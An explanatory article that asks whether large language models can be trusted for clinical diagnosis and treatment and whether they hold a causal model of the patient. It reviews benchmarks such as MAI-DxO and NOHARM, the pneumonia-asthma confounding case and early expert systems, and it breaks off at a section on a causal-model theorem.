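# Can large language models be relied on for clinical decisions, and do they model the patient?

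## What is a patient model, and why might a clinical decision need one?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Clinicians ask LLMs for diagnoses and treatment plans, and patients ask them whether a symptom needs a doctor. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) describes laypeople's growing use of LLMs for triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that a Microsoft tool that works towards a diagnosis step by step was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

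Critics can accept results like these and still object that an LLM lacks a patient model, which is an internal representation of one patient's condition that a system uses to explain findings and predict what will happen, including under treatment. They argue that without a stable picture of how causes lead to effects in the individual patient, an LLM's advice may fail when a case differs from those that medical text usually describes.

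Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision, and it is much older than LLMs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The FDA acknowledges that people use the term loosely, and it can cover a pop-up reminder, a guideline, a ready-made set of orders for one condition, a summary of the chart or help with a diagnosis. The term matters legally in the United States because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of these functions from the definition of a medical device.

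The relevant decisions are diagnosis (what is wrong), triage (how soon and where the patient needs care), test choice (what to find out next) and treatment. Diagnosis explains findings that already exist, while a treatment decision depends on the patient's future, which the decision itself will change. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that difference.

### From a patient's words to advice

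Suppose a woman of 41 types that she has had a headache since yesterday. The software cuts her message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and places them after the developer's instructions and anything else it has fetched, perhaps pages from her chart. This stretch of text is the context window, and it holds everything the model has to go on about her in particular. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and recomputes those lists layer by layer, so that the numbers for "headache" come to depend on the words around it. At the end it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

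P(tᵢ | t₁, t₂, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the next token and the terms after the bar are all the tokens so far. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The advice is the text it has added by the time the process stops.

The probabilities come from training. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical LLMs, describes the usual stages. In pre-training, the network learns to continue text from a large body of writing. Developers then fine-tune it on example questions with good answers. Next, people compare several answers to the same question, and a smaller network learns to predict their preferences. The developers adjust the LLM towards answers that the smaller network scores highly. Newer "reasoning" models also learn to write intermediate steps before they answer.

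Pre-training favours probable continuations, and preference training favours answers people like. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that neither accounts for a missed brain haemorrhage being far more harmful than an unnecessary scan. In their example, the woman with the headache does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the model does not ask. It offers tension headache and migraine as likely causes and assigns her to routine follow-up. This is under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs, and it could kill her.

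The case is a constructed one, and a model's behaviour can't safely be inferred from its training objective. A network can learn things that no one rewarded directly if they help it predict text, and medical text contains many warnings about sudden headaches. Pissarra and Souza (2026) argue in *Generated Context versus Governed State* that it is a mistake to infer from the next-token formula that a model contains no representation of a patient's state, because the formula specifies the inputs and outputs but not what forms in between. Finding out whether a model contains such a representation requires examining the model.

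### What would count as having one

Pissarra and Souza also offer a useful way to say what a patient model would contain. Nobody, human or machine, possesses the patient's true state. A care process observes parts of it, such as a blood pressure on Tuesday or a scan that somebody thought worth ordering. From that evidence a system forms a belief, which they write as a probability distribution. In a simplified form:

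belief(x) = P(the patient's state is x | evidence so far, treatments so far)

The belief about the patient differs from the evidence in the chart. A chart may hold two contradictory medication lists, but the belief has to include some judgment about which is current. It also has to cover the past and be revised as more becomes known, so a discharge summary that arrives in February changes the belief about an event in January.

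Four separate questions help in judging whether an LLM has a patient model: whether it represents information about the patient, whether it uses that information, whether its advice is stable, and whether its advice responds correctly to causal changes. For example, a 78-year-old man taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, falls and hits his head. The warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely, so it should shift the advice towards a scan.

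A model represents the patient's warfarin use if its activations carry that information. Researchers check with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact off the activations. If probes cannot distinguish patients on warfarin from other patials better than chance, the information is probably absent, although a simple probe can miss something that the network stores in a complicated form. A successful probe does not show that the warfarin affects the answer, since a network may carry information that it never uses. To test whether the information is used, researchers use steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. In this case, they weaken or reverse the warfarin signal and see whether the output changes. If the recommendation stays the same whatever they do to the signal, it does not depend on that signal.

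The other two properties can be tested from the model's behaviour, without access to the network. A tester writes a vignette, which is a short patient case, and runs a perturbation test by changing one feature and comparing the answers before and after. Stability means giving the same recommendation when only clinically irrelevant features change, such as the order of the sentences or a few typing errors. If the model recommends a scan, but recommends rest at home once the tester moves the medication list to the end of the case, it lacks stability. The answer should change when the tester changes a causal feature. Replacing "takes warfarin" with "stopped warfarin two years ago" should weaken the argument for a scan, and turning the stumble into a fall down a flight of stairs should strengthen it. The model fails this test if its advice stays the same or changes in the wrong direction.

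A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A program that orders a scan for every patient is perfectly stable but has no model of any patient. A language model might respond correctly to warfarin only because the words "warfarin", "fall" and "scan" often appear together in its training text, and then miss a newer drug with the same effect. One correct response is therefore weak evidence of a causal model, which describes which variables influence which others and can predict the effect of changing one of them. Many correct responses are stronger evidence, especially on combinations of facts that text seldom covers.

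### Observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened

"Responds correctly to causal changes" needs some unpacking, because causal questions come in kinds. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged them on a ladder with three rungs, which *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025) applied to LLMs that interpret laboratory tests. One clinical sentence for each, all about paracetamol and wheezing in children:

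- Observation: "Children who have taken paracetamol wheeze more often than children who have not."
- Intervention: "If I give this child paracetamol, she will become more likely to wheeze."
- Counterfactual: "This child took paracetamol and wheezed, and without it she would not have wheezed."

The observation can be true while the other two sentences are false. *Critique of impure reason* gives the reason, which is that a viral infection may lead to both the drug and the wheeze. A causal graph shows this with an arrow for each influence. One arrow runs from the virus to the paracetamol, because parents treat the fever, and another runs from the virus to the wheezing. If those are the only arrows, children on paracetamol wheeze more, but giving a child paracetamol does not affect the child's breathing.

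An intervention sets a variable from outside, which removes the arrows that normally lead into it. When a trial assigns paracetamol by coin toss, the virus no longer influences who gets it. Pearl's notation marks an intervention with "do". P(wheeze | paracetamol) is the probability of wheeze among children who happened to take the drug, while P(wheeze | do(paracetamol)) is the probability of wheeze if someone gives it. A counterfactual requires more still, because it concerns one child and takes into account what actually happened to her. No trial can show what happens to the same child both with the drug and without it.

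Clinical decisions are on the intervention rung, since prescribing a drug and sending a patient home are both interventions. To account for time as well, a decision-maker would want a world model, which represents how a system's state changes over time and in response to actions. In *Beyond Generative AI*, Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025) write it as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of the patient's next state given the present state and the action taken. They reviewed medical world models and graded them on a scale that starts with predicting the future, then moves up to predicting it under a given action, comparing alternative treatments, and finally planning. Most were on the two lowest levels. They warn that a simulated future can look realistic and still be wrong about what the treatment does. LLMs seem to have a related weakness. According to *EHRWorld* (2026), they reproduce clinical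 observations accurately at single points in time but struggle when the simulation has to continue from there.

Willems, Butterworth and colleagues (2026), in *Future Querying*, tested LLMs on prediction alone. They gave each model a patient's reports up to some date and asked about what came later. They call answering such questions well "a necessary, though not sufficient, condition" for acting as a medical world model. An old story about pneumonia shows how far a model that predicts well can still fall short of being one.

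### The asthma patients who did too well

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the story. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC measures how well a model ranks the patients who die above those who survive. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.)

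The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors believe the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real. Asthma patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

The table shows what happens if a hospital uses such a prediction to decide whom to admit. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from the study. In this example, every asthma patient in the training data went to intensive care and every other patient went to an ordinary ward. The hospital now admits anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 8%.

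| Illustrative figures | Patients with asthma | Patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Care in the training data | intensive care | ordinary ward |
| Risk of death in the data, which the model predicts correctly | 5% | 11% |
| Decision at the 8% cut-off | send home | admit |
| Risk of death at home | 20% | 14% |
| Risk of death in hospital | 5% | 11% |
| Deaths that admission prevents, per 100 patients | 15 | 3 |

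Both predictions are right, but the decision to send the asthma patients home is badly wrong. Of every 100 the hospital sends home, 20 die, whereas 5 would have died under the old practice. The model estimated P(death | asthma), which includes the effect of the intensive care that asthma patients received. To decide whether to admit them, the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)) and P(death | asthma, do(admit)). The difference between these two is largest for the patients the model ranks as safest.

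Testing for accuracy would not have caught this. Test patients from the same hospitals received the same care, so the 5% figure would be accurate for them too. More records of the same kind would not help either, because they include hardly any asthma patients who stayed at home, and no ethics committee would let a researcher send some home to find out what happens. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. They then set aside the neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody could see, and used logistic regression instead.

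Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project, of whom 10.86% had died. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the alternatives, and the asthma effect appeared again. The model also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Their remedy, which relied on medical knowledge from outside the data, was to delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand so that asthma raised the risk.

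People often retell the explanation as more certain than it is. In the abstract of the AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project said that asthma patients "probably" got faster admission. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which repaired a similar model by removing the asthma effect, says only that earlier and more intensive care could be the reason. None of this makes the prediction a sound guide to admission, because sending a patient home would reproduce neither the early arrival nor the intensive care.

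The pneumonia model does well on three of the four properties. It represents asthma as one of its inputs, and it uses that input, because asthma changes the score. The score is also stable, because the model reads a fixed list of 46 features, so differences in wording can't affect it. But the causal response is wrong, and that is enough to make the advice dangerous.

An LLM learns from different material, including both reports of treated patients who did well and textbooks that state that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. It can therefore learn a causal claim that no table of hospital outcomes would reveal. But learning the claim doesn't guarantee that the LLM will use it when advising on a particular patient who has asthma, three other problems and an incomplete history.

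### From MYCIN's rules to ABEL's patient-specific model

Researchers in medical AI were arguing about this fifty years ago, over programs whose contents they had written themselves. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes 200 rules, and MYCIN had almost 500 by 1978. Under a typical rule, if an organism of uncertain identity is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 to +1. MYCIN kept an orderly record of the patient's cultures, organisms and drugs, and applied chains of rules to that record to reach a recommendation.

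In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), eight outside specialists rated prescriptions for ten meningitis patients without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five Stanford specialists. The sample was small, but the cases were difficult.

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, was bothered that such a score does not measure whether a program represents the reasons for its rules. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under 7. The words were clear, but Clancey could not see why the rule was correct. Tetracycline discolours growing teeth, and MYCIN's rule leaves this out. A doctor who knows the reason can see when to break the rule, for instance when the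 infection threatens the child's life and no other drug will do. Patil (1981), in *Causal Representation of Patient Illness for Electrolyte and Acid-base Diagnosis*, made the broader complaint that the first medical AI programs mostly held associations between phenomena, without the underlying mechanisms.

In *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981) describe ABEL, a program for disturbances in the blood's salts and acidity. They contrast it with programs such as MYCIN, whose interpretation of a patient was a ranked list of possible diseases. ABEL built what they called a patient-specific model, a network linking the patient's findings and the program's hypotheses by cause and effect at five levels of detail. At the top level, diarrhoea causes dehydration. At lower levels, diarrhoea causes a loss of fluid from the lower gut, that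 fluid contains water and sodium, and losing both reduces the volume of fluid outside the cells.

One of their examples shows what the extra machinery was for. A patient has diarrhoea and has also been vomiting, but the program has no record of the vomiting. Both drain potassium from the body, and the patient's blood potassium is now too low for the diarrhoea alone to explain. An earlier program, PIP, would have attributed the whole deficit to the diarrhoea, and the low potassium would then no longer have counted as evidence of vomiting. ABEL could calculate how much of the deficit diarrhoea of that severity would cause and keep the rest as an unexplained component that needed another cause. This gave a reason to look for something the patient had not mentioned, which the woman with the headache also needed.

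*Modeling Knowledge of the Patient in Acid-Base and Electrolyte Disorders* (1982) describes ABEL as still under development, with its treatment side at a preliminary stage, and ABEL never became proof that clinical decisions need a patient model. Patil and colleagues also acknowledge in the paper that older programs had reached expert-level performance on some problems with very poor representations. They suggest this was possible because most medical cases contain a lot of redundant information. If several findings point to the same disease, a program can miss the mechanism and still get the answer. On that view, a patient model is useful in the minority of cases where findings conflict, diseases interact or a fact is missing. Patil and colleagues say that physicians, too, understand a case partly through familiar associations and only partly through physiology. There is now a mathematical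 theorem on whether good decisions strictly require a causal model.

Nobody wrote a patient model into an LLM. If an LLM has one, it formed during training and exists as patterns of activation while the LLM processes a case. ABEL kept its patient model from one visit to the next, and other parts of the program could consult and correct it. An LLM on its own starts again from whatever text it receives. Pissarra and Souza describe the difference this way: "The representation may exist; the object does not." They work for a company that sells software for maintaining such an object, and they grant that a developer can attach one to an LLM from outside.

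The difference matters most in human review, when a clinician checks a model's advice before it affects care. A reviewer of ABEL's conclusions could in principle follow the links and find the wrong one. A reviewer of an LLM's advice has the text of the answer, perhaps with written reasoning and a stated confidence. That confidence helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A fluent answer also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

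## How accurate are language models on clinical cases?

A clinician who can't inspect the reasons behind an LLM's answer may settle for knowing how often such answers are right. Their accuracy depends heavily on what information the tester gives the model. An examination question includes the relevant facts and usually a set of answer options. A complete written case also gives the facts, but without answer options. In a staged case, the tester releases the facts gradually or only in response to the model's questions. A real record contains whatever the staff wrote down, relevant or not.

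LLMs do best on examination questions. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares them with physicians on a prenatal diagnosis examination. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly, and the models were, overall, at least as accurate as a mid-career physician. But on questions that gave a patient's history, stage of pregnancy and test findings, even the best model trailed the chief physician by up to 25 percentage points. All the questions came from one examination in one field, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The models seem to be worse at combining the facts of a case than at recalling medical facts.

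### Twenty-one models on 29 staged cases

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 general-purpose models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. In each case, the model reads the patient's history and gives a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. It then chooses tests, names a final diagnosis and answers questions about management (treatment and follow-up). A fifth category covers miscellaneous reasoning questions. Every model worked through every case three times, producing 16,254 answers, which medical students marked against the manual's key.

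The staged cases were easier than a real consultation. A model that got the differential diagnosis wrong still received the next batch of findings, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, from Mass General Brigham, the researchers' hospital group. An early mistake therefore didn't hurt a model later, and no model had to work out which facts were missing.

According to the hospital group's announcement, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an "appropriate" differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Taken at face value, the second figure would mean that LLMs are nearly useless at the start of a case.

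The marking scheme affects how the failure rate should be interpreted. The manual's questions are "select all that apply", and Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question offers eight conditions and a model judges each of them correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all eight right is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so it fails 83% of such questions. The failure rate alone can't distinguish that model from one that is completely unable to identify what is wrong with the patient.

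Other results in the paper suggest that many of the failed lists were partly right. In a statistical analysis of average accuracy, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions. If they were right on more than 90% of final diagnoses, they typically scored around 70% on differentials, which is compatible with the 80% failure rate only if the accuracy measure gives partial credit. Differentials were still the weakest of the five categories for both old and new models, but the weakness is much smaller than the failure rate suggests.

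The failure rate also doesn't show what kind of mistake the models made. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where a physician would keep several possibilities open, but under their rule a list can fail for being too long as well as too short. The rule also treats all omissions alike. For the woman with the sudden headache, leaving out a brain haemorrhage could be fatal, while leaving out sinusitis would hardly matter, yet either would count as one failed question. The study didn't give physicians the same test, so it is unclear how often a doctor would have produced a perfect list.

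To summarise each model in one number, the researchers built an index called PrIME-LLM. They plot the model's accuracy in the five categories along five spokes of a wheel, join the points and divide the area of the resulting pentagon by the area that a perfect model would cover. If a₁ to a₅ are the five accuracies in order around the wheel, the index works out as

index = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

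The index is meant to reward balanced competence, so that a model that is excellent at final diagnosis doesn't look good overall if it is poor at choosing tests. The models scored between 0.64 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 0.78 (Grok 4), a wider spread than their raw accuracies, which ran from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from the formula, because a model with the same accuracy in every category scores the square of that accuracy, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The models rank almost identically on the index and on raw accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

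The index doesn't always reward balance either, because it depends on which categories happen to sit next to each other on the wheel. These made-up profiles all have the same average:

| Accuracy in the five categories, in order | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A model that fails two neighbouring categories completely gets a higher PrIME-LLM score than one that is equally good at everything. Real models have far less extreme profiles, so this probably made little difference to the ranking, but a score of 0.78 does not mean "78% correct".

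The models may have performed below their best because the researchers left web search and optional reasoning settings off. But the cases are public, so some models may have been trained on them, which could have raised their scores. Models built for reasoning averaged 0.76 on the index, against 0.67 for the others, and newer releases generally beat older ones from the same company. Models released since the study probably score higher.

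### Records from an emergency department

Real records are messier than teaching cases, and researchers began building LLM tests from them fairly recently. In July 2024, Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert released *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making*, a dataset of hospital cases of abdominal disease for testing LLMs. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which researchers soon compared with doctors in a much larger study.

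*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) is a preprint by a team mainly from Harvard, Stanford and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Science* published the study in April 2026 without the word "Superhuman" in the title, according to M3 Global Research's listing. Its six experiments tested the model on diagnosis and management, with more than a hundred physicians for comparison. In some of the experiments, the model received a complete written case all at once, then gave a differential diagnosis and proposed the next test.

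In the experiment closest to practice, researchers gave the model the records of 76 patients whom an emergency department had already treated and asked it for a second opinion. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed both the doctors and GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, on diagnoses and decisions about care across the whole study. In one emergency case, the patient's records included a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model picked this out and correctly suggested that it was the real cause of the patient's trouble.

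The answer in the lupus case depended on connecting an old fact in the chart with a new complaint, which resembles what a model of the patient is supposed to do. But a learned association between the words could have produced the same answer, as with warfarin and the head scan.

The experiment also started from records made by emergency staff, who had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to write down. If a nurse has already asked the woman with the headache how quickly the pain came on, and has recorded the answer, the model doesn't have to do the hardest part of her case.

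### MAI-DxO chooses its own questions

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has to gather the facts of a case itself. This is the system mentioned earlier that was claimed to be more than twice as accurate as general physicians. Microsoft's researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint of the study that *Science* published in October 2026.

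A case begins with two or three sentences. One, for example, describes a man of 52 in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in the blood. From there MAI-DxO can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A single LLM plays five doctors who debate which of these to do:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with a probability for each, and revises it after every finding.
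- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold. Another LLM, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers only specific questions. If MAI-DxO orders a test that the real patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. A third LLM, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct. Physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave the diagnosis away. Their scores agreed well with the Judge's.

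In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 wrongly diagnosed a toxic reaction to antibiotics, after ordering a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison available inside the hospital in the first round. MAI-DxO then asked about hand sanitiser, the simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, for a total of $795.

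Across all 304 cases, though, most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. In the preprint, o3 alone solved 78.6% of them, and the standard panel raised that to 81.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Running several panels and combining their answers raised accuracy to 85.5%. The panel more clearly reduced o3's average cost of tests, from $7,850 to $4,735, while weaker models gained more in accuracy. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) likewise reports that the results depend strongly on the underlying model and that the gains on emergency cases are limited.

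The comparison with physicians drew most of the criticism. The 21 physicians in the preprint were all generalists from the United States and Britain, and they solved only 20% of the cases they saw. The researchers had barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources, partly because the published solutions are on the web. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that doctors in practice have textbooks, colleagues and imaging resources, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions.

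The *Science* version answers part of this objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that in this version MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases, while physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online references. References therefore closed a little under a quarter of the gap. But each physician still worked alone, and the study included no specialist teams. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer normally refers the patient rather than solving the case alone. The figures are good evidence that the system knows more medicine than one generalist does, but they don't show how it compares with a hospital.

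The published study adds a set of more ordinary emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. This partly answers the worry that the system is only good at puzzles. The cases come from hospital records, but Nori, Daswani and colleagues note in *SDBench*, their page about the benchmark, that they are closer in form to discharge summaries. Doctors write discharge summaries after the diagnosis is known, and these tend to be tidier than notes from a patient's first hour in the emergency department.

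Every patient in the journal's cases has a serious disease, so nobody could measure how often MAI-DxO would find illness in a healthy person. The simulation counts costs in dollars and excludes pain, danger and waiting time, which matter when the next test is a biopsy. The Gatekeeper replies accurately and in clinical language, whereas patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes lie. None of the three permitted actions changes the patient, so the benchmark tests how well MAI-DxO gathers observations but not how well it uses interventions, such as giving a drug and watching what happens. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

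### From diagnosis to treatment

On written tests, treatment decisions look only slightly harder for LLMs than diagnosis. In Rao and colleagues' analysis, scores on management questions were about 8 percentage points lower than on final-diagnosis questions and 13 points higher than on differential-diagnosis questions. The o1 study found strong performance on management as well as diagnosis.

Results are less reassuring on tests of whether advice could harm someone. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark, NOHARM, built from electronic consultations, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The benchmark distinguishes harm by commission, which comes from recommending something dangerous, from harm by omission, which comes from leaving out something the patient needs. The researchers also scored doing nothing as a reference option, to measure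 the harm of inaction.

*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises results from a benchmark of 1,100 tasks across ten specialties, with 12,747 expert annotations. The researchers tested 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. In the worst result, physicians judged that the recommendations could cause severe harm in 24.6% of cases, though no patient received the advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A tool that could seriously harm about one patient in four would be unusable without someone checking its recommendations.

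Omissions in an LLM's advice can go unnoticed. Suppose a 78-year-old man who takes warfarin hits his head, and an LLM advises cleaning the wound, taking paracetamol for the pain and reviewing his risk of falling. Each recommendation is sensible, so a reader who checks them one by one will find no mistake. But the advice leaves out the head scan, and he may die of a bleed. A test with one correct diagnosis per case cannot detect this kind of error.

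*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in six models. It scored harm from what a model said (commission) separately from harm from what it left out (omission), with higher scores being worse. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission, while Anthropic's Opus averaged 0.16 and 0.79. Llama 4 Maverick did worst on omission, at 2.28. The researchers had ranked GPT-5.2 and Opus beforehand as the most heavily trained for safety. Training that makes a model cautious about dangerous statements may do little to stop it from leaving out necessary ones, although six models are too few to establish that. An Opus model did the scoring, which is a reason to be cautious about Opus's top ranking.

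None of this contradicts the high scores for diagnosis. An LLM can name the disease correctly and still give an incomplete plan, and an open request for advice leaves far more room for omissions than a question with listed options. The systems and cases also differ between studies, so subtracting one percentage from another would be meaningless. For someone deciding whether to rely on an LLM, the NOHARM figures are nevertheless more relevant than the 90% for final diagnoses, because the plan is what reaches the patient. (Whether physicians catch such omissions when they work with a model is a matter for trials.)

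### What a score reveals about a patient model

A program that ignored the patient could not name the right disease in 83% of 304 very different cases, so the LLM must represent and use at least some of the facts of each case. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result, because in the preprint MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended.

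An accuracy score doesn't show which facts the model used, or how. Suppose a test has 100 cases, of which 90 follow a familiar pattern and 10 combine facts in a way that medical text seldom covers. One system relies on familiar associations and solves 81 of the familiar cases and 1 of the unusual ones. Another works out what is happening in each patient and solves 74 of the familiar cases and 8 of the unusual ones. Both score 82%. Critics of LLMs predict failures in the unusual cases, and an overall percentage can't confirm or refute that. Small samples make the prediction even harder to test. The emergency department experiment had 76 patients. At that size, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about nine points in each direction, and only a handful of the patients may be unusual in the relevant way.

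Editors choose the journal's cases for difficulty, so success on them counts against the view that LLMs can only handle typical patients. But a rare disease can still have a well-documented pattern, and an LLM trained on more case reports than any doctor has read may recognise it by association. A harder test could be a common disease in a patient whose other illnesses and drugs change how it usually presents.

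A low score is just as ambiguous, because a model could follow a patient's condition well and still fail Rao and colleagues' differential diagnosis questions by adding one reasonable disease that the answer key leaves out.

MAI-DxO comes closest to having a patient model that someone could inspect, because Dr. Hypothesis lists three leading diagnoses with their probabilities and revises them as findings arrive. This list is roughly what Pissarra and Souza describe as a belief about the patient, and a clinician can read it because it exists as text outside the network. But it is a limited model, because it doesn't cover how the patient would respond to a drug or to being sent home.

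The old pneumonia model predicted deaths accurately, but using it to decide whom to admit would have sent the wrong patients home. A diagnosis score can't reveal this kind of error, because the test ends before anyone treats the patient. Tests of treatment advice are better suited to finding it, but they compare the advice with what experts recommend, and an LLM can reproduce the experts' usual recommendation without estimating how the treatment would affect this patient.

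## Does reliable decision-making require a causal model of the patient?

The argument for requiring a causal model is that treatment decisions depend on the effects of actions, which records of past care don't directly reveal. Conditions also change, as when hospitals revise their admission rules, new drugs come into use, or a clinic in one country uses a system trained mostly on another country's patients. A system that has learned only which findings tend to occur together can't identify which of those associations will still hold after the change. According to this argument, only a system that models cause and effect can be reliable across patients and hospitals.

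The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. A system might have learned rules of thumb that happen to keep working under new conditions, without knowing the causes. Whether such rules could keep working under every change is a mathematical question.

### A ward where nobody has a fever

Suppose the doctors on a ward must decide whether to give each new patient an antibiotic. The two relevant variables are whether the patient has a bacterial infection, which the doctors can't observe, and whether the patient has a fever, which they can measure. In this illustration, 40 of every 100 patients have an infection, and 36 of those 40 have a fever. Of the 60 without an infection, 6 have a fever. A missed infection counts as 10 points of harm and an unnecessary antibiotic as 1 point.

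The best policy on this ward is to treat only the patients with a fever. This misses 4 infections and gives 6 patients unnecessary antibiotics, for a total of 46 penalty points. The total would be 60 if everyone were treated and 400 if nobody were.

The hospital then opens another ward for the same kind of patient, where nurses give everyone paracetamol on arrival. In this example, the paracetamol removes every fever but does not affect the infections. A "fever-only" policy treats only patients with a fever. A "drug-aware" policy also treats only patients with a fever on the ordinary ward, but treats everyone if a drug has suppressed the fevers.

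| Illustrative figures, per 100 patients | Ordinary ward | Paracetamol ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an infection | 40 | 40 |
| Patients with a fever | 42 | 0 |
| Harm under the fever-only policy | 46 points | 400 points |
| Harm under the drug-aware policy | 46 points | 60 points |

The two policies give identical advice for every patient on the ordinary ward, so testing there cannot tell them apart. On the paracetamol ward, the fever-only policy leaves all 40 infections untreated. The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective had the same weakness.

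More data from the ordinary ward wouldn't help either. The counts fit two causal graphs equally well, one in which infection causes fever and one in which fever causes infection. If fever caused infection, lowering the fevers would prevent most of the infections. Only about 7% of patients on the paracetamol ward would be infected, and the fever-only policy would be best. Nobody believes that fever causes infection, but the causal direction can be uncertain for less familiar pairs of variables.

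### Richens and Everitt's theorem

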